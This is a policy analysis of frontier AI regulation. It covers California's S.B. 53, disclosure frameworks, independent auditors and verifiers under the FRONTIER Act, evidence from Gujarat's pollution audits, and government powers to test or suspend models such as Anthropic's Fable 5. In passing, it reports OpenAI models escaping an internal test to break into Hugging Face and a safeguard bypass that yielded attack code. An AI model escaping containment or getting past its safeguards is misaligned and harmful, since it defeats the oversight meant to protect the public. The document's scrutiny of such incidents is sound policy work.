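Both accounts could be partly true, since an employee can raise a real danger and break a confidentiality rule in the same conversation. S.B. 53 would probably not protect that conversation. METR isn't a public authority or part of OpenAI's management, so the statute doesn't cover telling only METR about a danger, however serious the danger is.

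The researchers would have a better case if they had first raised the same concerns with their managers, because the law protects internal reports. If the researchers could show that those reports contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would then have to meet the high standard of proof. The outcome would depend on what they told METR, whether they had already raised it inside the company, and whether it concerned a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law.

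The gap matters because frontier companies increasingly rely on outside evaluators. OpenAI had asked METR to help assess what its models did in the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator that hears only what managers approve can miss the most important problems. But a law that protected disclosures to any outside expert would let staff hand out dangerous technical details or trade secrets. Legislators could protect disclosures only to evaluators the company has hired, under the same duty of confidentiality. Companies might respond by hiring fewer evaluators, unless the law required them to use one.

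### The argument for starting with disclosure

After vetoing S.B. 1047, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and they published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It argued that good policy needs evidence, and that developers hold much of that evidence. One of its examples was the tobacco industry, which knew about the dangers of smoking long before the public did. The report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. S.B. 53 follows the report's emphasis on gathering evidence and standardising disclosure. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* contrasts this approach with prescriptive controls.

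Anthropic made a similar argument in its July 2025 proposal, *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. It wanted the largest developers to publish a framework and a summary of their tests, and it wanted the law to prohibit them from lying about their compliance. It argued that stricter government standards could be out of date within months because evaluation methods change so fast. In an October 2026 report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, John Bailey also argued for disclosure as a first step.

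This argument does well on the necessity step of the proportionality test. The leading companies already publish frameworks, so requiring them to continue costs little and mainly affects companies that would have stopped or never started. The information also helps legislators decide whether they need more expensive rules. S.B. 53 also had a political advantage. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that he had tried to write a meaningful bill that Governor Newsom would sign. Pho reports that by September, however, Wiener was saying Newsom should have accepted the original bill.

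The California report influenced S.B. 53, but it recommended assessment by outsiders as well as disclosure, which weakens it as support for disclosure alone. S.B. 53 requires a company to describe its approach to using outside assessors, but does not require it to use any.

### Complying with a weak framework

A company can satisfy a disclosure law with a framework that does very little. The three state laws require a framework to cover ten topics, from capability thresholds to the security of model weights, but set no minimum for any of them. Suppose a developer promises to add safeguards only when its model gets a perfect score on a very hard biology test. If it publishes and keeps that promise, it has complied on this point, even if a model that scored 95% would already be dangerous. Illinois's audits will not fix this, because they will check only whether companies follow their frameworks.

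The penalties may even weaken frameworks. A company can be penalized for breaking a precise promise, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vague ones. It can also loosen a promise at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A disclosure law makes changes like the end of Anthropic's pause commitment easier to see but does not prevent them.

Whether a developer has complied with S.B. 53 can depend on the wording of its own safety framework. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high, and the group argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI had not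 put in place. OpenAI denied any breach. It said that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that those safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act on its own for long periods.

The dispute is some evidence for disclosure, because an outside group could compare a release with a published promise within days. But OpenAI wrote the ambiguous sentence and benefited from its ambiguity. If the attorney general had sued, a judge would have had to decide what the company's framework meant, without an independent standard for what it should have required.

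Legislators could keep the disclosure duties and add minimum standards. A bill introduced in the New York State Senate on 15 May 2026 would require the state's new AI office to adopt such standards for large developers' frameworks by 1 July 2028. Under the existing RAISE Act, the office can already demand more information from developers, including details after an incident. This power could remedy the lack of detail in incident reports, but it probably wouldn't let the office reject a framework for being too weak.

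## Independent audits of developers

Illinois will soon require outside audits of large frontier developers, and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationwide. People use "audit" for at least three different checks, so how much an audit adds to a company's own claims depends on what the auditor examines.

| Check | Question | Access the auditor needs | What a clean result shows |
|---|---|---|---|
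| Compliance audit | Does the developer follow its own framework? | Test records, decisions and staff | The developer kept its promises, however weak they were |
| Adequacy assessment | Would the framework keep risk acceptably low if the developer followed it? | The same, plus unpublished risk analysis, security arrangements and the reasons for each threshold | The assessor judges the promises strong enough |
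| Model evaluation | What can the model do, and how does it behave? | The model, preferably including a version without refusal training, and enough time and computing power | These testers did not find the danger they were looking for |

Suppose that Cedar, the hypothetical developer, promises extra safeguards for any model that scores 80% on a biology test, and its new model scores 72%. Three reviewers could reach different conclusions and all be right. A compliance auditor would pass Cedar if it ran the test properly. An adequacy assessor might object that the 80% threshold is too high because a model scoring 65% could already help someone make a weapon. An evaluator with better prompts might get the same model to score 84%.

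ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, would combine model tests with inspections of the company. Tests can show that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing about it, and inspections can show that the company never ran its tests.

Inspections depend on good records. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight under the FRONTIER Act begins too late because the Act does not secure records made at the time of each decision. If Cedar wrote down its reasons for a release only when the auditor arrived, the auditor could judge whether the reasons were sensible but not whether anyone had considered them before the release.

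### Assurance levels

Two auditors can answer the same question with very different degrees of confidence. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage and his co-authors propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels to rate this confidence. Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

Level 1 is close to what leading companies already arrange. An outsider examines a system for a limited time, with limited access, and relies heavily on what the company says. At higher levels the auditor sees more private information, looks at the whole company and relies less on the company's word. Level 4 is continuous checking that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditor, so countries might be able to rely on it in a treaty. Brundage and his co-authors recommend level 1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general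 and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

The scale makes it harder for a company to advertise a two-week test as a thorough inspection. But the level measures how closely the auditor examined the company, not how safe it is. The public would learn much more from a level 3 audit that found serious problems than from a clean level 1 audit.

### The yearly compliance audit

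Under the U.S. House of Representatives bill of July 2026, a large developer would hire an auditor each year. The auditor would not need a licence, but it would have to show that it was competent, including by having experience employing or contracting people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee could not depend on the result. However, the developer would choose the auditor, and could choose a different one the next year if it disliked the report.

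The report would assess whether the developer had "substantially complied" and explain any material deviations. It would also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. The developer would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

AVERI praised the bill but asked for clarification of some of its auditing provisions, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying*. The bill has two clear problems. One clause requires the developer to send the government a redacted audit report, while another requires it to send an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. The first deadline for hiring an auditor is also the deadline for publishing the framework, so the first audit might have very little past conduct to check.

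### Licensed verifiers for the largest developers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026) combined compliance and adequacy in a single "audit and assessment" by an IVO. The July bill separates them, so that only very large developers need an IVO. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, compares the distinction to grading an essay, where a glance will confirm that the student answered the question but judging the argument takes real work.

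The separation is incomplete. A very large developer would still need the yearly compliance audit, and its IVO would also judge whether the developer conformed to its framework, so two outsiders would check the same thing.

An organisation applying for a licence would need a plan that covers its tests and methods, how it would prescribe fixes and check them, how it would keep up with new technology, and who would do the work. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to find the plan adequate and the applicant independent of the AI industry, and could take advice from expert panels.

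The IVO would then apply the bill's benefit-risk test to the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards, including for models that the company uses only internally. It would have access to unredacted records, staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules, but only narrow ones, and the IVO would have to report any material limit on its access. Each assessment would go like this:

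1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the government and the developer at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to negotiate over the findings before officials see them.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives its opinion on whether those actions are enough.
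4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government a response that includes the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If an IVO decides that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident. If the IVO finds that a model fails the test in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who can then consider an emergency order.

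Under the bill, an IVO could find a developer's safeguards inadequate every six months for years, and unless the danger was imminent, the developer would only have to respond to each report. The published reports might still embarrass the developer into acting.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if its plan was materially misleading, if the IVO departed from the plan in an important way, if it lost its independence, or if technology made its methods obsolete. An IVO could also lose its licence if models it had verified failed the test, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and that the models failed because the developer did not make it. This exception is a good rule because it gives an IVO a strong reason to record problems in writing.

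### Regulatory markets

King traces the idea behind IVOs, which predates the bill, to an April 2023 proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar then at the University of Toronto, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In what they called a regulatory market, the government chooses an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Each company must buy the services of one of these regulators, which compete to find cheaper and better ways to achieve the outcome. Hadfield and Clark hoped this would attract money and talent that government agencies cannot, while the government still set the goals.

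Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* promotes a voluntary version, in which companies opt in to earn a trusted signal and "legal clarity". The FRONTIER Act is stricter in one respect, since very large developers could not opt out. But its IVOs would have less power than Hadfield and Clark's regulators, because they could recommend changes but not order them.

Regulatory markets work best when the government can observe outcomes. It can compare regulators by counting car crashes, but a catastrophe may be so rare that a lenient regulator's record looks as good as a strict one's. Suppose a lenient IVO's clients run a combined 1.5% risk of catastrophe each year and a strict IVO's clients run 0.5%. After ten years, the lenient IVO would have an 86% chance of a clean record, compared with 95% for the strict one. The government would have to judge IVOs by their methods, which requires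 much of the expertise the market was supposed to supply.

### Illinois, the EU and the clauses legislators removed

Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, calls it the main difference between the state's law and those of California and New York. The audits check only whether developers follow their own frameworks. The duty covers developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it would apply to Alder, the invented company with a popular assistant, but not to Cedar, which the federal bill would cover. Neither the duty nor the bill would cover Birch, which spends heavily but sells nothing.

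Under the EU's Code of Practice, a signatory must have qualified outsiders evaluate its model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. It is exempt if the model is similarly safe to an older one, or if it looked for evaluators early, for example through a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint a qualified one. In that second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

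This exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, because the lack of one could otherwise block a safe model. But the developer sets the pay, the access and much of the timetable, so it can make the work unattractive and then report that nobody suitable applied. A regulator could guard against this by reviewing the terms the developer offered as well as the outcome of its search.

California's S.B. 1047 would have required yearly compliance audits from 2026, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A draft of its successor, S.B. 53, delayed the audits until 2030, and legislators then removed them. New York's legislators also dropped a yearly audit from the RAISE Act before passing it. Opposition seems to have weakened since then. Illinois kept its audit requirement, and CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the plan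 for third-party reviews, although an audit is easier for a company to support if it expects to choose the auditor.

### What happened when polluters chose their auditors

The main objection to private auditing is that auditors will be lenient with the companies that pay them. The best evidence comes from Gujarat, a state in western India, where the government required many polluting factories to get a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid a private auditor.

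Four economists, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test another system. They described the results in a 2013 paper, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. The two-year experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers randomly chose 233 of them for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four features:

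- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates in their emissions, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

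Auditors who worked under both systems at once became more truthful only under the new one. This suggests that the old system's problem was mostly its incentives, and that replacing dishonest auditors would not have fixed it. But the experiment made all its changes together, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the fixed fee or the repeat measurements.

IVOs would probably be more tempted to be lenient than Gujarat's pollution auditors, although some differences could make leniency less likely. An IVO would be far more prominent than a local pollution auditor, and its lead assessor would sign each report. King expects verifiers to build up a track record and compete on quality, and thinks no developer wants one known for being slow or incompetent. But a developer might also avoid an IVO known for finding expensive problems. Losing one client could cost an IVO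 half its income, while a pollution auditor has many other factories to turn to. Leniency would also be harder to prove in AI, because an engineer can expose a false pollution reading with a second measurement, but no instrument measures whether a safety framework is adequate.

The July bill's ban on fees that depend on the result would not remove auditors' incentive to report favourably. Gujarat's auditors had that incentive even without a bonus, because the factory could hire someone else next time.

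### Assignment, funding and re-checks

The FRONTIER Act would let developers choose both their compliance auditors and their IVOs. The most direct remedy is for the government to assign them instead, so that auditors have much less to fear from displeasing a developer. But auditors who receive work automatically have less reason to improve, which weakens the competition that Hadfield and Clark wanted. The government could assign more work to the auditors whose findings hold up best, but it would have to check those findings itself.

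ARI proposes that, once the market is mature, a developer would choose one IVO for each type of risk and the government would assign another. Any large difference between their findings would prompt a review. This would cost more because two organisations would do the same work, but each IVO would have a reason not to be lenient, knowing that another was examining the same company.

Even if a developer is assigned an examiner, it still pays that examiner. ARI would send all fees through a fund run by the regulator, rotate the examiners and limit how much of an IVO's revenue could come from any one developer. The revenue limit is hard to apply in such a small industry. With a 25% limit, an IVO that did no other work would need at least four clients. If there were five developers and each used one IVO, only one IVO could have four or more clients.

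Specialisation would help, and ARI would accredit IVOs separately for each type of risk. Five specialist IVOs could each examine all five developers for one risk, so that none got more than about a fifth of its revenue from one company. But each would then have a monopoly in its speciality, and the government would find it hard to revoke its licence. Accounting has had this problem. After Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 over its work for Enron, four large firms audited most big American companies. In 2005, prosecutors settled with one of them, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared leaving only three such firms.

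Re-checking a random sample of an IVO's findings is cheaper than a second full audit. If the government repeats one in five findings at random, an IVO that has softened three has a 49% chance of being caught on at least one. The July bill lets the Under Secretary order an assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings but does not require one, and an official with little staff may never order one. ARI proposes that government examiners permanently do a share of the work for every type of risk, partly so that the IVOs' findings can be compared with theirs. Comparison works better for the facts behind an opinion, such as a test score or a missing record, than for the opinion itself.

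### Should victims be able to sue an auditor?

Investors who relied on a company's accounts can sue an accountant who was careless. The FRONTIER Act would give a licensed IVO much stronger protection. If a model it had assessed caused a catastrophe, only people who were seriously injured, or representatives of those killed or seriously injured, could sue. They would have to prove wilful misconduct, not just carelessness, by clear and convincing evidence. An IVO that had acted consistently with its legal obligations could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

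The case for immunity is that few organisations would accept the work without it. An IVO with $50 million in yearly revenue could not pay for $1 trillion of damage, and insurers would probably refuse to cover that risk. The risk of bankruptcy might also lead an IVO to demand every conceivable safeguard, whatever the cost.

ARI would accept limited protection from liability while government examiners cover the same ground, and withdraw it once public safety depends mainly on the IVOs. It thinks "there could be nothing worse for frontier AI safety" than a strong IVO market with immunity for its own negligence. The timing makes sense, but full liability later would make insurance a problem again. Congress could instead make a negligent IVO liable for up to, say, ten times the assessment fee. That would be a serious loss for the IVO, but one an insurer could price. The insurer would also have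 a reason to inspect the IVO's work, which the government might otherwise have to do alone.

### Are there enough qualified auditors?

Several organisations already test frontier models, including METR, SecureBio and Frontier Design Group. But an IVO's job also includes judging security, governance and the company's reasoning about risk. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors evidently expect a shortage, since the bill has the Government Accountability Office report every year on how many IVOs exist, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are. A separate Senate proposal, the VET AI Act, would have NIST study AI assurance methods, resources and demand, according to the Office of Sen. John Hickenlooper's *Auditors would verify risk management claims of AI companies*. It would also set up a committee to recommend qualifications for auditors.

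King hopes that licensing will attract engineers who used to work at major AI companies, along with experts from insurance and government safety institutes. Former employees know where to look for problems, but they may own shares in their former employer or hope to return. Strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of the best candidates, and pay would have to be high to attract the rest.

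ARI concludes that public examiners must do all the work until a designated official certifies that enough private capacity exists for a particular type of risk. IVOs can then take over some of the compliance audits. Under ARI's plan, the government never delegates the adequacy assessment, because deciding what is safe enough also shapes the next set of standards. ARI expects public examiners to be competent but too few to examine every developer continuously, so IVOs would mainly add capacity.

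The FRONTIER Act relies on private independent verification organizations (IVOs) to judge whether developers' safety measures are adequate, and the government supervises the IVOs. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns in the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that this private market will take years to set up.

Public examiners can fail too. ARI's model is the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks, but the Fed's own review of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, found that its supervisors had identified serious weaknesses and not made the bank fix them fast enough. These supervisors did not depend on the bank for fees, which removed one reason for leniency, but examiners also need the authority and the will to make companies fix the problems they find.

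They need money as well. The June draft authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have overseen the IVOs. The July bill gives that job to the new Under Secretary, who would have 180 days to write the rules on licensing, minimum framework contents and model changes. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* lists these and other duties and argues that the bill does little to create an office that could perform them. King also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI, but as a source of testing methods rather than as a regulator.

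ARI has the better argument on adequacy. How much catastrophic risk the public should bear is a political question, and a private company that sells assessments is poorly suited to answer it. Private firms would do better to start with compliance audits, because these resemble the work accountants and security auditors already do, and another examiner can check the result against the same records.

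## Government power to test and stop a model

An auditor can report that a model is unsafe, but only a government can force a developer to withdraw it. Governments could use four kinds of power:

- Testing by agreement lets government experts examine a model because the developer chooses to cooperate.
- Compulsory testing makes the developer submit the model before release, but the developer still decides whether to release it.
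- An emergency order suspends or restricts a model after an official finds a specific danger.
- A licence is permission that the developer needs before it can release the model or, in some schemes, before it can train it.

The main difference between an emergency power and a licensing law is that the first leaves a model available unless officials act, while the second keeps it off the market until they approve it.

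The table compares a version of each. Testing by agreement follows the White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Compulsory testing comes from OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for Congress from the same day. The emergency order comes from the FRONTIER Act, as Rep. Trahan's office summarises it. The licence comes from *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal by ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence.

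| | Who decides | On what finding | Within what time | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by agreement | The developer decides on release; the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify | The model's cyber abilities pass a classified threshold | Government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model | None, but the developer can decline to take part |
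| Compulsory testing | The developer, after CAISI reports | None needed for release | A deadline in the statute; if CAISI misses it, the developer may release | None, but the developer can reject CAISI's advice |
| Emergency order | The Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one | Expedited hearing, then federal court |
| Licence | A new regulator | The developer meets the safety requirements | None stated | None stated |

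### Testing by agreement

CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. The June order added a second channel, in which the security agencies have a larger role. A developer can ask whether its model is a "covered frontier model", give the government early access, and work with officials to choose which trusted partners get access next. Only cyber abilities count towards whether a model is covered, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

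The White House finished this framework by early August but did not publish it. *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the threshold is classified and that officials share it with developers and researchers "as appropriate". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders still did not know in mid-October which models the framework covered.

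Officials have a good reason to keep the test questions secret, since a developer could train its model to do badly on them. But they could publish the steps of a review, and how long each may take, without revealing the questions.

### Compulsory testing without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI has the staff and equipment. CAISI would examine the model's abilities, its safeguards and the remaining risk, and could recommend changes but not block a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and say how it had responded.

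The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, objects that this requirement would be only as effective as CAISI's capacity allowed, because a developer could release its model whenever CAISI missed its deadline. Suppose CAISI has two teams, each team needs three weeks per model, and the deadline is six weeks. If five developers submit models in the same week, the teams can finish four, and the fifth developer can release its model unexamined.

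The institute also points out that the blueprint relies on test methods that do not exist yet and uses undefined terms such as "severe risk". OpenAI partly accepts this, since it wants CAISI to build its expertise before taking on new duties. But that leaves open when testing would become compulsory.

A public warning could still deter a developer. If the developer released a model against CAISI's advice and the model then caused harm, victims could use the warning as evidence that the developer knew about the danger. The blueprint opposes blanket protection from liability, but the institute notes that the blueprint states this only as a principle and leaves others to define a workable standard.

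The government can also have a deadline for its review and still have the power to block a release. An American drug company can generally begin human trials 30 days after it submits its plans to the Food and Drug Administration, unless the agency puts them on hold. Congress could set a similar rule for AI models, which would let an examiner who found a serious danger stop a release without letting a slow review delay it indefinitely.

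### Emergency and corrective orders

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use. The Secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too close to allow it. A final order would require a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, and renewing it would require a new finding. Together, the two orders could keep a model off the market for 135 days before the Secretary had to justify a renewal.

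Each order would have to state its basis, its restrictions and the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, then challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and then in the appeals court there. The penalty for breaking an order would be up to $10 million per violation per day, ten times the bill's ordinary maximum, and a wilful breach would be a crime.

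Revisions in November added a power to order corrections, so a developer can be required to fix the problems its verifier identifies, not merely respond to the criticisms. A corrective order would often be more proportionate than a suspension. For example, if a better filter would remove the danger, users could keep using the model while the developer installed the filter.

An order to stop a model works only if the developer can shut it down. California's S.B. 1047, a 2024 bill, would have required developers to build the means to shut down the training run, the model and every modified version under their control before training a covered model. They would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

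Opponents said the shutdown duty would discourage people from building on openly published models. In response, legislators limited the duty to copies the developer controls, and the bill passed both chambers. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting mainly to its thresholds for model size and cost, so the veto is weak evidence against a shutdown duty, although S.B. 53 left the duty out.

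### Powers to block and licences

In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would go further than the FRONTIER Act. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on its terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

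The negotiators had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. The reported terms leave unclear whether a developer would have to wait for approval or could go ahead unless the government objected. If it had to wait, the bill would create a licensing system.

Anthropic's June 2026 proposal would also let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing, which is why the Institute for Security and Technology compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration's testing of aircraft. This power is the clearest difference between Anthropic's proposal and OpenAI's.

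ControlAI would go much further and require three types of licence. A developer would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a data centre would need one to operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. Anyone building an application on a licensed model would need the third, though approval would be automatic if the application did not significantly increase the model's abilities. A safety board could order a shutdown, and the regulator could revoke licences and delete systems.

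The data centre threshold of 10¹⁷ FLOP per second is very low. About a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, can reach it, so many universities and small companies would need a licence. A data centre running at exactly that speed would take 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to train a model at the training threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

ControlAI would also prohibit AI systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks or that improve other AI systems. Read literally, the second ban would stop a developer from using an AI coding assistant to work on its next model. These rules are meant to prevent superintelligence as well as make each release safer. Someone who thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone could consider them proportionate, but they are very hard to justify if you think the danger is mostly that AI will help people carry out cyberattacks.

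### The directive to Anthropic

None of these proposals was law in June 2026, when the US government intervened against two developers within two weeks.

Anthropic released its new model on 9 June in a public form, Fable 5, and a restricted form, Mythos 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected.

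On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had got round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also contacted the administration. Officials spent hours the next morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. The Anthropic source told Axios that officials gave the company a 90-minute deadline at 1 p.m.

The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, access to either model without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

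The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the bypass gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the results as a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

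Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the technique had produced working attack code for one vulnerability, and that all eight other models the company tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion. But Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, also told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

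The letter relied on two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it tell a company that it needs a licence because a product might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before used these provisions to demand a licence for every foreign person in the world.

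It is also doubtful that answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department said that remote access to software is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would be unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

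The government's best reply is that a foreign company could use a model's answers to train a copy, a technique called distillation. But Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exempt the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though people can laboriously work out the source code from it.

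An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. On 26 June the department let certain trusted partners use Mythos again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown.

The dispute ended through negotiation. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models, staff to work with official testers, and computing power for their research. A corrective order could have required the same classifier without making every user wait for it.

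### The request to OpenAI

Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI released the model to about 20 partners on 26 June. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" and that this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement.

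No public document cites a legal power for the request. Tom's Hardware also reports, citing unnamed sources, that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model publicly without approval. CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's engineers stayed in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released it to everyone on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official disputed that, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with companies.

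### Was this licensing without rules?

Many commentators call the June interventions a licensing system in effect. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) criticises the lack of due process for Anthropic, regardless of whether the decision was wise. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the directive the "mandatory preclearance regime" that the executive order had disclaimed ten days earlier.

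The directive did not break that order. The disclaimer says only that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing, and another section leaves agencies' existing powers intact. But a company that read the order on 2 June could reasonably have expected to decide for itself when to release a model.

"Licensing" is literally accurate in Anthropic's case because the letter demanded a licence, although the letter came three days after release and concerned foreign users. OpenAI was legally free to refuse, but it had little reason to think a refusal would end the matter. Two weeks earlier, the government had shut down a rival's best product within hours of failing to persuade the company to withdraw it.

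"Without rules" is also mostly fair. Export law has many rules, but none specified what tests a model had to pass before release. Anthropic says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The framework finished in August may have supplied some rules, but companies outside the process can't read them.

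The FRONTIER Act would have helped Anthropic in some ways. The Secretary would have had to state a reason for the order and the conditions for lifting it. Anthropic's tests of other models would also have been directly relevant, because the bill doesn't count help that is already publicly available.

The right to go to court would have helped less. A provisional order can last 45 days, more than twice as long as Fable was unavailable, and a judge might not have ruled in time. The most valuable protection is therefore the standard the Secretary must meet before acting.

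The bill also makes its emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That might not rule out another directive like the one in June, since the Commerce Department could say it was acting against foreign military intelligence instead. Congress could prevent this by making the emergency procedure the only way to restrict public access to a frontier model on security grounds.

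### The argument for approval before release

Supporters of licensing can argue as follows:

1. Some harms from a model are irreversible.
2. Developers sometimes misjudge their own models.
3. Government examiners would catch some of these mistakes.
4. Catching them is worth the delay and the safe models that examiners would wrongly hold back.

So a developer should need the government's approval before release.

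The first premise is strongest for models whose weights the developer publishes, because nobody can recall them. Anthropic took less than five hours to turn off Fable, so a government can wait longer to act against a model that runs only on the developer's computers. Even then, an attacker might learn something from the model in the first week, and shutting it down later wouldn't undo that.

The record supports the second premise, but it also shows a limit of requiring approval only before release. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July escaped from an internal test, so a licence that applied only to public release would have come too late. ControlAI's training licence and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could also apply to models that only the developer uses.

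The third premise can hold even if officials know no more than the developer. An examiner who is worse at finding dangers can still catch some that the developer misses, because the two make different mistakes, and government testers have classified intelligence that companies lack. But Fable is a discouraging example. The US government helped test its safeguards before launch, yet it was Amazon that reported the bypass. Either the official testers missed it or they did not think it serious.

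False alarms make the fourth premise the hardest to establish. Suppose developers submit 100 models, and two are dangerous in ways the developers missed. An examiner who catches half of the dangerous models and wrongly stops one safe model in ten would block one dangerous model and about ten safe ones. That could still be worthwhile if the dangerous model would have caused a catastrophe and the safe ones were delayed by only a few weeks, but it would be much harder to defend if each false alarm took a year to correct.

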